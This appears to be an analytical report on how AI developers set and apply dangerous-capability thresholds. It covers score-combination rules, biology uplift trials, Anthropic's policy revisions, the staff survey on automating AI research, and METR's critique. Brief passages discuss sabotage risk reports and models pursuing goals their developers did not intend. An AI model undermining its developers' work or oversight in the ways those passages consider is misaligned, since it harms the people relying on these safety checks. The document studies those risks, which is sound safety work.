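In three of the four cases, the last result below the threshold was only about two thirds of the way to it, and one of the next two models exceeded it. Anthropic did describe Claude Sonnet 3.7's deduplication score as close to the threshold, which was fair warning three months ahead. There was hardly any warning on the training task. In the September 2025 figures, the score had fallen from 2.8 times for Claude Opus 4 to 2.5 times for Claude Opus 4.1, and it more than doubled in the next model.

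The hard SWE-bench score, by contrast, was at 91% of its threshold in September 2025 and still only 96% in February 2026. A score's distance from its threshold was a poor guide to how soon a model would reach it. By February 2026, Anthropic considered most of its automated AI research tests saturated and expected to stop using them.

#### Two extrapolations and their outcomes

A forecast that extends a trend can be too early or too late. In May 2025, a straight line through the scores of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 would have risen by 5.5 percentage points a month and reached 50% around the end of July. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43.8% in August, and six months later the best score was 48.2%. A developer that had planned around the forecast would have prepared too early, which costs money but does no harm.

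For cyber skills, by contrast, the trend underestimated progress. Epoch AI fitted a linear trend to its cyber index from early 2025 onwards and found that the April 2026 version of Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of it, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. A developer that had used the trend to schedule safeguards for Mythos Preview's level of skill would have planned for roughly November 2026 but needed them in April.

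Seven months is longer than the 178 days between threshold and danger in the faster example, so a developer that relies on a forecast to decide when to test next could miss the crossing. Testing every substantially new model before anyone uses it widely is safer, because a jump like this one comes with a particular model and can come between scheduled tests.

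## Combining several scores into one verdict

A developer usually tests a model on several suites, and the rule for combining the scores can decide the verdict. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on the two long virology tasks for which Anthropic set a rule-in threshold of 80%. The capability is ruled in if one score over 80% is enough, but the model stays in the range that calls for more testing if both scores must be over 80% or if the evaluator uses their average, 77.5%. That average also mixes a best-of-five score with a pass@5 score.

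Each way of combining scores makes an assumption about how harm comes about.

| Rule | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Average all tasks | Skills are interchangeable, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another |
| Weight suites by importance | Skills are interchangeable at different rates, and the developer knows the rates |
| Trigger if any suite crosses its line | One dangerous skill is enough, because people can supply the rest |
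| Trigger only if all suites cross | The harm requires every skill, and the model has to supply them all |
| Weigh everything by judgement | Skills combine differently in each threat, and experts can tell how |

### Averages and weak stages

Suppose a harmful project has four stages and a model has to complete them all without help. One model succeeds 90% of the time at three stages and 10% of the time at the fourth. Another succeeds 70% of the time at every stage. Both average 70%. If the stages are independent, the first model completes all four stages about 7% of the time (0.9³ × 0.1), and the second about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

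The average is also a poor measure of progress. If the first model's weak stage improves from 10% to 40%, its average rises by only 7.5 points, but its chance of finishing quadruples to 29%. If one of its strong stages improves from 90% to 100% instead, its chance of finishing rises only from 7.3% to 8.1%.

Weights help only if the developer knows where the weak stage will be. With 70% of the weight on the fourth stage and 10% on each of the others, the first model scores 34% and the second still scores 70%, which puts them in the right order. But a model with the same weakness at the first stage would score 82%, even though its chance of finishing is also 7%. A geometric mean (here, the fourth root of the product of the four rates) avoids this problem because it gives 52% for either model with a weak stage and 70% for the second model.

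Anthropic has used "all" rules, which require a model to meet every criterion, for some tests of dangerous capability. In one biosecurity test, a design had to meet two requirements. Every model produced designs that met one requirement, but none produced a design that met both. Reporting a separate completion rate for each requirement would have made the models look closer to success than they were.

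Requiring a model to pass every test can also be too strict. Anthropic set a threshold at human-level performance on each of four biology research tests. Claude Opus 4 reached that level on three and fell well short on the fourth, which involved interpreting scientific figures. The model was therefore below the threshold, but that weakness would hardly hold back a person who can read figures.

### When people supply the rest

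Suppose a skilled person has the same success rates as the first model in the example, 90% at three stages and 10% at the fourth. That model would not help the person, because both are weak at the fourth stage. A specialised model succeeds 5% of the time at each of the first three stages and 90% of the time at the fourth. It averages only 26% and would almost never complete the chain alone. But if the person does the first three stages and the model does the fourth, they complete the chain 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time, compared with 7% for the person alone.

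So a model that averages 70% doesn't improve this person's chance of success, while one that averages 26% makes it nine times as high. For someone else, the order could be reversed. No rule that uses only the models' scores can rank them correctly for both people, because the ranking depends on what each person can already do.

In Musheno's analysis for CSIS, a state, a criminal group or a trained expert starts with some of the necessary skills, money, materials and access, and AI may supply some of what is missing. Musheno wants evaluators to specify who the actor is, what that actor already has and which bottleneck the model eases.

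Gekker and colleagues similarly recommend focusing on skills that are bottlenecks for attackers, cover the hardest part of the work, or let an attack grow in scale. They also say that a pass or fail score on the whole task suits the threat of a model acting alone. When the threat is a model helping a person, an average over subtasks is more suitable, since success at a single subtask may be all the help that person needs.

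### What happens as suites are added

If a model is flagged when any suite's score reaches its threshold, adding suites produces more false alarms, because a harmless model has more chances to reach a threshold by luck. If a model is flagged only when all the scores reach their thresholds, adding suites produces more misses, because a dangerous model has more chances to fall below one. If each suite has a 5% chance of flagging a model that lacks the skill and a 10% chance of missing a model that has it, and the errors are independent, then using two suites raises the false alarm rate to about 10% under the "any" rule and the miss rate to 19% under the "all" rule.

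| Number of suites | "Any" rule: false alarm for a model with none of the skills | "All" rule: miss for a model with all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |

In practice the errors often have a shared cause, such as a poor scaffold, so the error rates would rise more slowly than this.

A developer can offset the extra false alarms by raising the threshold on each suite. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% with ten suites, each suite's rate can be only about 0.5%. If scores for harmless and dangerous models follow bell curves of the same width, this raises each suite's miss rate from 10% to about 36%. A model with just one dangerous skill would then go undetected under an "any" rule more than a third of the time.

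#### A study that combined both rules

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of rule can matter. The researchers, mostly from Amazon, set their criteria in advance and asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with either a pre-release model or ordinary internet access. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

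| Criterion | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans materially better than with the internet alone | No | No | Yes | No |
| At least 10% rated as expert-level instruction | Yes (69%) | Yes (19%) | Yes (68%) | Yes (26%) |
| Technical instruction in at least 70% of cases | Yes (98%) | Yes (96%) | Yes (96%) | Yes (97%) |
| Estimated chance of success above lines based on past attacks | One of two lines | No | Yes | No |

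Gupta and colleagues required the model to meet all the criteria in a domain, and it did so only in the radiological one. A rule requiring any one criterion would have triggered in all four domains. The team added safeguards for the radiological domain before wider release and reported that the model no longer crossed the thresholds when they retested it.

The two criteria about instruction had no effect on this verdict because the model met them in every case. A criterion that every model meets never changes the verdict under a rule that requires all the criteria, and it always triggers a rule that requires only one of them.

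A gain on any one of several measures was enough to meet the first criterion, but it had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. To limit false alarms, the researchers used the *Bonferroni correction*, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows.

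Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue against relying on such strict corrections in safety tests. They consider it worse to overlook a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe than to raise a false alarm, so they think researchers should report the uncorrected results as well. As with confidence bounds, how strict the correction should be depends on whether a false alarm leads to more testing or halts a release.

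#### Judgement after the scores

Experts can consider factors that a fixed rule leaves out. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 six computational biology tests, each with a lower and an upper threshold. On four tests, the scores were clearly below the range of concern. On the other two, a substantial number of the models' answers exceeded the lower threshold, which would have counted as a warning under an "any" rule. Anthropic still concluded that the models were far from the dangerous capability, partly because the models could score high on some tests by finding published answers instead of doing the analysis.

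This is a sensible reason to discount a score, but Anthropic gave it after seeing the results. A developer that wants this flexibility could say beforehand which faults would justify discounting a high score, then fix any that appear and rerun the test.

### From completed tasks to harm

Even correctly combined scores are of little use if success on the tasks doesn't carry over to the real activity. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether it does in the 153-person laboratory trial that Musheno cites. They randomly assigned people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks, three of which formed the core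 of a virology workflow.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If two more people with AI had succeeded and two fewer without it, the ratio would have been about 2.

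The trial had little statistical power because few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They estimate that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Results for the separate tasks and steps were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. As in the four-stage example, better results on many parts didn't produce more complete successes. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for one core task but often recommended the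 wrong materials for another.

The models participants could use included Claude Opus 4, which had scored 83% and 72% on Anthropic's written virology tasks. This is good evidence that high scores on written tasks can overstate how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory. The gap may be partly because beginners can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

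The models in the trial were already dated when Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, since Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by then. The trial also didn't test whether people could obtain materials or set up a laboratory, because the researchers provided both. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Measuring uplift instead

*Uplift* is what people achieve with a model beyond what they achieve without it. Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to measure it routinely, and they express it as a ratio:

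U = performance with AI / performance without AI

In the four-stage example, the specialised model gives the skilled person an uplift of 66% / 7.3%, or 9, while the model with the higher average gives an uplift of 1. The ratio measures the person and model together, which the model's own scores don't. Vaccaro and colleagues would also test the AI alone, to find out whether people added anything or just passed on its answers.

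Anthropic used this ratio in its 2025 trial of bioweapons planning. The control group's plans scored 25% on average, and plans by people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53. Anthropic had decided that the risk would be acceptable with an uplift of up to 2.8 and that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. It considered 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule out the dangerous capability.

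The ratio is sensitive to the control group's score, which Anthropic reported as 25%, plus or minus 13 percentage points. If the true average was 20%, the same 63% would be an uplift of 3.15, which is over the lower line. No model could have reached the upper line of 5, because when the control group scores 25%, even perfect plans give an uplift of only 4. If people score zero without AI, any success with it makes the ratio infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny.

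They also argue that calling a model safe should require showing that the uplift lies within limits set beforehand, not just finding "no significant difference". By this standard, the trial by Hong and colleagues is more informative than it first appears, because its whole interval is below 5. The interval is even below Anthropic's lower line of 2.8, although Anthropic set that line for written plans. This is fairly strong evidence against a very large uplift for those beginners and models, but it leaves room for a moderate one.

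Most earlier uplift studies are harder to interpret. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of models on harmful tasks. Six found no significant effect, and four didn't report how many people took part.

### Task rates against uplift trials

The main advantages of task rates are speed and cost. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants, and experts graded each of the roughly 700 resulting plans four to six times. A laboratory study takes still longer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that ethical review, experiments and analysis could take weeks to months. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

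A trial's result also applies to a particular model, group of people and set of tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model may change during a trial and that people in the control group may use AI anyway. Both happened in the trial by Hong and colleagues. New models released during the trial became available to the AI group, and four people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally, though excluding them didn't change the conclusions. The guidelines also require stronger evidence than usual for new causal claims, with a significance level of 0.005 instead of the 0.05 that Vaccaro and colleagues would accept. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a 95% chance of detecting an effect, and keeping that chance at the stricter level requires about 50% more participants.

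Defenders of task rates can also make a weaker argument, which is that a rate fixed in advance leaves a company less room to explain away a bad result. Researchers can fix the criteria for an uplift trial in advance too, and Hong and colleagues registered theirs publicly. They later lowered the success threshold for one task to a fifth of its original level, but before they knew which participants had used AI. Task rates also leave the developer plenty of discretion, because it chooses the tasks, the scoring rule and the budget.

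Critics of task rates are right that a high score can't show how much a model helps a real person. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly. It can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Adding another written test, or combining the existing ones differently, wouldn't settle how high the risk is. An uplift trial could, if it was large enough and the models in it weren't already out of date.

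Defenders of task completion rates are right about their use in early screening, because a low score on a well-chosen rule-out evaluation can make a trial with hundreds of people unnecessary. Task rates are also a more direct measure than such a trial when the model would act alone, as in self-replication, because the model has no human user to help.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate how uplift depends on benchmark scores, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run another trial when the prediction exceeds a set level, or occasionally as a check. There is little data for this so far. Anthropic's planning trial gives comparable figures for three models: 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. Three results are too few to show reliably which benchmarks predict uplift, and a new model will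 often score above all the models in the data. For now, such a prediction could help a developer decide when to run the next trial, but it would be a poor reason to skip one.

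## What developers did when scores reached the threshold

Claude models reached some of Anthropic's score thresholds in 2025 and most of them by early 2026. In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024, Anthropic (2024) had already stopped defining dangerous autonomy as a 50% success rate and instead described it in words. A model would cross the new threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute.

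### The 2024 policy

The policy kept the tasks that take a person two to eight hours, but the ability to do a wide range of them became a *checkpoint*, a level of ability that a model would reach before the full threshold. If a model had not reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would conclude that it had not reached the full threshold either. If it had, Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security measures in place or nearly so, and promised to publish an update and begin testing for the full threshold. The main text gave no score for the checkpoint. Anthropic set the 50% and 20% lines for Claude Opus 4 later, when it chose the tests.

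The policy also required Anthropic to make a convincing case that it had identified the most likely threats, that its tests gave strong evidence the model lacked the relevant skills, and that a realistic attacker could not get much more out of the model than the tests had. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the decision and then sent it to the board.

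Anthropic called the new approach "more flexible and nuanced", and its review of the first year shows why it wanted flexibility. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to provide the promised sixfold safety buffer, because nobody could predict such a buffer confidently. An Anthropic employee later wrote that the elicitation had been significantly too weak, but that the models were too far below the thresholds for this to matter, a defence that would not apply to models scoring near the thresholds.

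SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, objected that the policy had become vaguer when it should have become more specific. Without a number, it argued, Anthropic could change the threshold as its models improved, and outsiders would have to trust the company's judgement. Another critic of Anthropic agreed that the new policy was vaguer but replied that the old one had never been precise, since Anthropic had called the five tasks in it placeholders.

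The reply is right about the old number, but it doesn't address SaferAI's concern about the new policy. Anthropic could have fixed the imprecision by publishing a better set of tasks. SaferAI also made a slightly inaccurate comparison between the old definition of self-replication and the new threshold for AI research, which is a different ability. The closest successor to the 50% rule was the checkpoint, which Anthropic had to apply seven months later.

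### Claude Opus 4

In March 2025 Anthropic divided the research threshold into two levels. AI R&D-4 is the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's job, and AI R&D-5 is the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically. For a model at AI R&D-4, the policy required ASL-3 security and an *affirmative case*. This is a written argument that identifies the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend and explains how the company has reduced them.

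In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 crossed the checkpoint's 20% line on the data-deduplication task but stayed under the 50% line on the hard SWE-bench problems. Anthropic declared the first test saturated, went straight to the higher threshold, and concluded that the model was below it. It based what it called a "holistic assessment" on scores well under the ASL-4 lines on most tests and on a small staff survey in which every researcher agreed that the model couldn't do an entry-level researcher's work.

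Crossing the threshold therefore led Anthropic to drop the test but didn't settle whether the model had reached the checkpoint. This made little practical difference for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic gave it ASL-3 protections anyway based on its biology results. It mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-2 even though it had also crossed the deduplication threshold. This was not a clear breach of the policy, which had only stated an aim to have ASL-3 security by the checkpoint.

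In biology, by contrast, Anthropic applied the stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not determined that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, but it couldn't clearly rule this out. Several outside testers had reported that the model behaved qualitatively differently from any they had tried before. The decision followed the burden of proof intended in the 2024 policy and didn't depend on a score reaching a threshold.

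A company can also change what a threshold requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in the same month, commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This version changed a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Previously, Anthropic had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

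### From scores to a staff survey

In November 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5 had "just barely reached" the cutoffs it had set on its tests for ruling out AI R&D-4, and it gave more weight to a survey of staff. It also promised to write a *sabotage risk report* for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, examining whether the model might undermine the company's work and what would stop it. This would make the tests less important, because the report would meet the AI R&D-4 requirement for an affirmative case and Anthropic could comply with its policy without deciding whether a borderline model had crossed the threshold.

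Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of the automated autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a new survey to determine that the model was below the AI R&D-4 threshold. The three surveys differed in their respondents and questions.

| Model | Who answered | What Anthropic asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | A small number of technical staff who had each spent over two hours testing the model | Could it completely automate a junior machine learning researcher? | All said no |
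| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 of the model's heaviest users in the company | Could it fully automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job? | All said no |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 technical staff, including some in infrastructure and maintenance | With three months of work on scaffolding and tools, is it more likely than not that it could replace an entry-level researcher? | 11 said no and 5 said yes in some form, before follow-up |

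Three of the five thought the replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

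The respondents also estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Some had seen it finish a week of entry-level work in less than a day with some guidance. But they said it lacked taste, struggled to revise a plan in response to new information, and lost track of large codebases. Anthropic's records of internal use showed that the model failed many real tasks that a new researcher would have found straightforward.

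These observations are relevant, and a suite of short tasks would miss them. A model can pass every eight-hour test and still be unable to manage a month of ambiguous work. But Anthropic had not set a threshold for the survey in advance. It said only that it would expect many positive answers, across most areas of Anthropic's work, if a model had reached AI R&D-4.

Anthropic called its conclusion that the model was below the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it couldn't tell how far below the model was. The 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold suggested that better tools might improve the model's performance further, and Anthropic thought it highly likely that a model could cross the threshold in the near future. It published the promised sabotage risk report on 10 February 2026.

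#### The objections

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, called the decision crazy and contrary to the spirit of the original policy. He thought the original commitments would probably have required Anthropic to pause development. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, called the process "objectively nuts". He blamed much of this on the lack of outside pressure on developers to do better, and had some sympathy for Anthropic because it was asking for that pressure.

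Barnett's claim is difficult to check because the 2023 policy had no threshold for automating a researcher's job. It did require a pause if a model came close to the danger point before Anthropic had defined the next safety level, and Anthropic had left ASL-4 largely undefined. Under the rules in force in February 2026, however, a model at AI R&D-4 needed only ASL-3 security and an affirmative case. Anthropic already had that security and published a report meant to serve as the affirmative case, so deciding that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4 would have changed its formal duties little.

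The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the survey question. He argued that a developer has to rule out the capability, so a 10% chance that the model has it should count as crossing the threshold. Asking whether the chance is over 50% cannot detect a 10% chance. He also asked how many positive answers would have forced Anthropic to act, and suspected that the follow-up had reminded people how much depended on their saying no. He still thought that releasing the model under ASL-3 was correct and that other developers' systems were worse.

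The objection about the 50% question is the most damaging. Anthropic would have reported 0 of 16 whether all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40% or at 1%, because either estimate would have led them to give the most reassuring answer available.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) confirms this from the questionnaire itself. The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR recommended adding an answer for a chance of under 1%, or letting people write any percentage. It found other problems too:

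- The survey's title and opening told staff that their answers would help decide whether the model was ASL-4, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure.
- One of the five never directly answered that the chance was below 50%. The accurate result was therefore 15 people below 50% and one without a direct answer.
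- METR's own trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

METR also questioned the threshold. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the research direction, progress could speed up greatly even though no researcher's job had been fully automated. A model could then create the danger the threshold is meant to detect while every respondent truthfully answered no.

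METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied largely on evidence from after the release, including its own evaluations and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research. It would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. So the decision appears to have been right, but the survey didn't justify the confidence Anthropic drew from it.

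### A biology threshold that moved

The Claude Opus 4.6 tests are also a direct example of what SaferAI had warned about. In the trial where experts wrote a virology protocol with the model's help, graders also counted how many of 18 possible critical failures occurred. Fewer failures mean a more helpful model. Anthropic had previously said that an average below 25%, or 4.5 failures, would be an important sign of rising capability. For Opus 4.6, it lowered this threshold to 10%, or 1.8 failures, so a model has to be considerably better to reach it.

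| Model | Average critical failures | Distance from the old line (4.5) | Distance from the new line (1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.8 |

All three models were on the safe side of both the old and new thresholds, so the change didn't reverse any conclusions, but it widened the margin by 2.7 failures. If Opus 4.5 had improved by as much again as it had over Opus 4, it would have crossed the old threshold but remained a full failure short of the new one. Anthropic explained that, after further analysis and expert advice, it thought the lower threshold better reflected the obstacles people would meet when turning a written protocol into laboratory work. That may well be correct. Anthropic also disclosed the change next to the result, so readers could apply the old threshold themselves.

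Claude Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to cross the lower thresholds on all six computational biology tests, so those tests no longer provided reassurance. Based on the trial, expert red-teaming and its own risk modelling, Anthropic still judged the model to be below the next capability threshold, but wrote that it could not rule this threshold out as clearly as it would like.

Anthropic had no formal threshold for cybersecurity, the one domain where its policy didn't require new safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the Cybench challenges it attempted, and Anthropic said its current benchmarks could no longer track progress. In response, the company sped up its detection of misuse and said it might block malicious traffic in real time.

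### What replaced the score lines

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the sabotage report. Anthropic said that preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company could not say whether they had passed them. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty weakened that case. It also warned that some of the protections it had planned for more capable models might be impossible to put in place without collective action.

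The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit the company to following those recommendations unilaterally. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists public goals, and Anthropic will report its progress on them. *Risk Reports*, published every three to six months, assess overall risk using evidence about a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards in place. These reports can include task-completion rates, but no particular score determines the conclusion.

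Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two definitions of automated AI research. Meeting either is enough:

1. Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
2. AI progress is running, or Anthropic expects it to run, at twice the normal rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

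Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 81, so the second definition would require growth of about 81 times in one year. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

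No share of completed tasks could establish either condition. Both conditions are closer to the actual concern than a set of bug repairs is, and the second would cover METR's example of people directing AI that does the rest of the work, if that doubled the pace. But an acceleration can be observed only after the process has begun. METR recommended tracking things that might change earlier, such as the efficiency of algorithms and spending on the inputs to research.

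The first definition also sets a much higher bar than AI R&D-4 did, because it concerns the entire research staff rather than one junior researcher's job. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. A separate threshold covers part of the gap. It applies to AI systems with extensive access to sensitive work once it is plausible that they could carry out serious sabotage, so Anthropic doesn't have to prove that a model has this ability before making the case for safety.

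Anthropic has revised the new policy several times. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that doubling the rate of progress doesn't mean doubling researchers' productivity, and that the company remains free to pause development. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold now depends on whether a model could replace scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

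With fewer fixed numbers, more depends on whether outsiders can check Anthropic's reasoning. GovAI welcomed the Roadmap and Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company wouldn't keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In its outside review, METR found the missing answer in the survey, but it finished the review in late April, more than two months after Anthropic released the model. Under the pilot's terms, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it neither did so nor removed anything.

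#### Comparison with an earlier model

Anthropic's newer system cards also compare models with each other. In May 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not exceed the capabilities of the company's most capable model. If Anthropic has already assessed the risks of the stronger model, much of that assessment should also apply to a weaker one.

Task scores are still useful for comparing how dangerous two models are, unless the tests are saturated and both models score close to 100%. The comparison has to cover each danger separately, because a model that is weaker overall can be stronger in one field. Even among versions of Claude Opus 4.6 from the same training run, Anthropic found that some did better in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomy. The comparison is also no more reliable than the original assessment of the stronger model.

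### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also distinguish a warning score from the capability itself. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, uses *indicators*, which are test results OpenAI chooses in advance to signal that a model may have reached a capability threshold. A model that reaches an indicator gets a closer review. The framework describes the thresholds themselves in words. For example, the highest cybersecurity level, Critical, includes the ability to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems without human help.

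In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. A completion rate could support such a designation but isn't enough to establish it, because the Critical level doesn't specify a percentage.

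In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's test results met Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cybersecurity, which the company sets below the capability level that calls for stronger protections. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached that level, but it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards.

Google's response came closest to how a score threshold with a safety buffer should work. The company began preparing when the score reached the threshold, while it still judged the capability to be out of reach. Anthropic's autonomy thresholds were supposed to work similarly, but when models crossed them, the company had few harder tests ready and turned to its staff. With Astra, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out the highest level to assigning it within a month, which mainly affected who could use the model's full abilities.

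### What the law requires developers to disclose

According to Anthropic, voluntary policies like its own helped shape California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. All three call for developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but none prescribes a test score.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their thresholds. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

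Developers can use the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office their frameworks, including the risk tiers, and their reports on each model. The public may see only a summary, so the regulator can learn much more about a threshold than an outside researcher.

These rules make it harder to replace a policy quietly, but a developer can probably still change the pass mark of a single test without changing its published framework. The move from 25% to 10% critical failures was such a change, and readers know about it because Anthropic reported it in a system card. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so anyone following how it uses a threshold has to read the policy, the compliance framework, the Risk Reports and the system card for each model.
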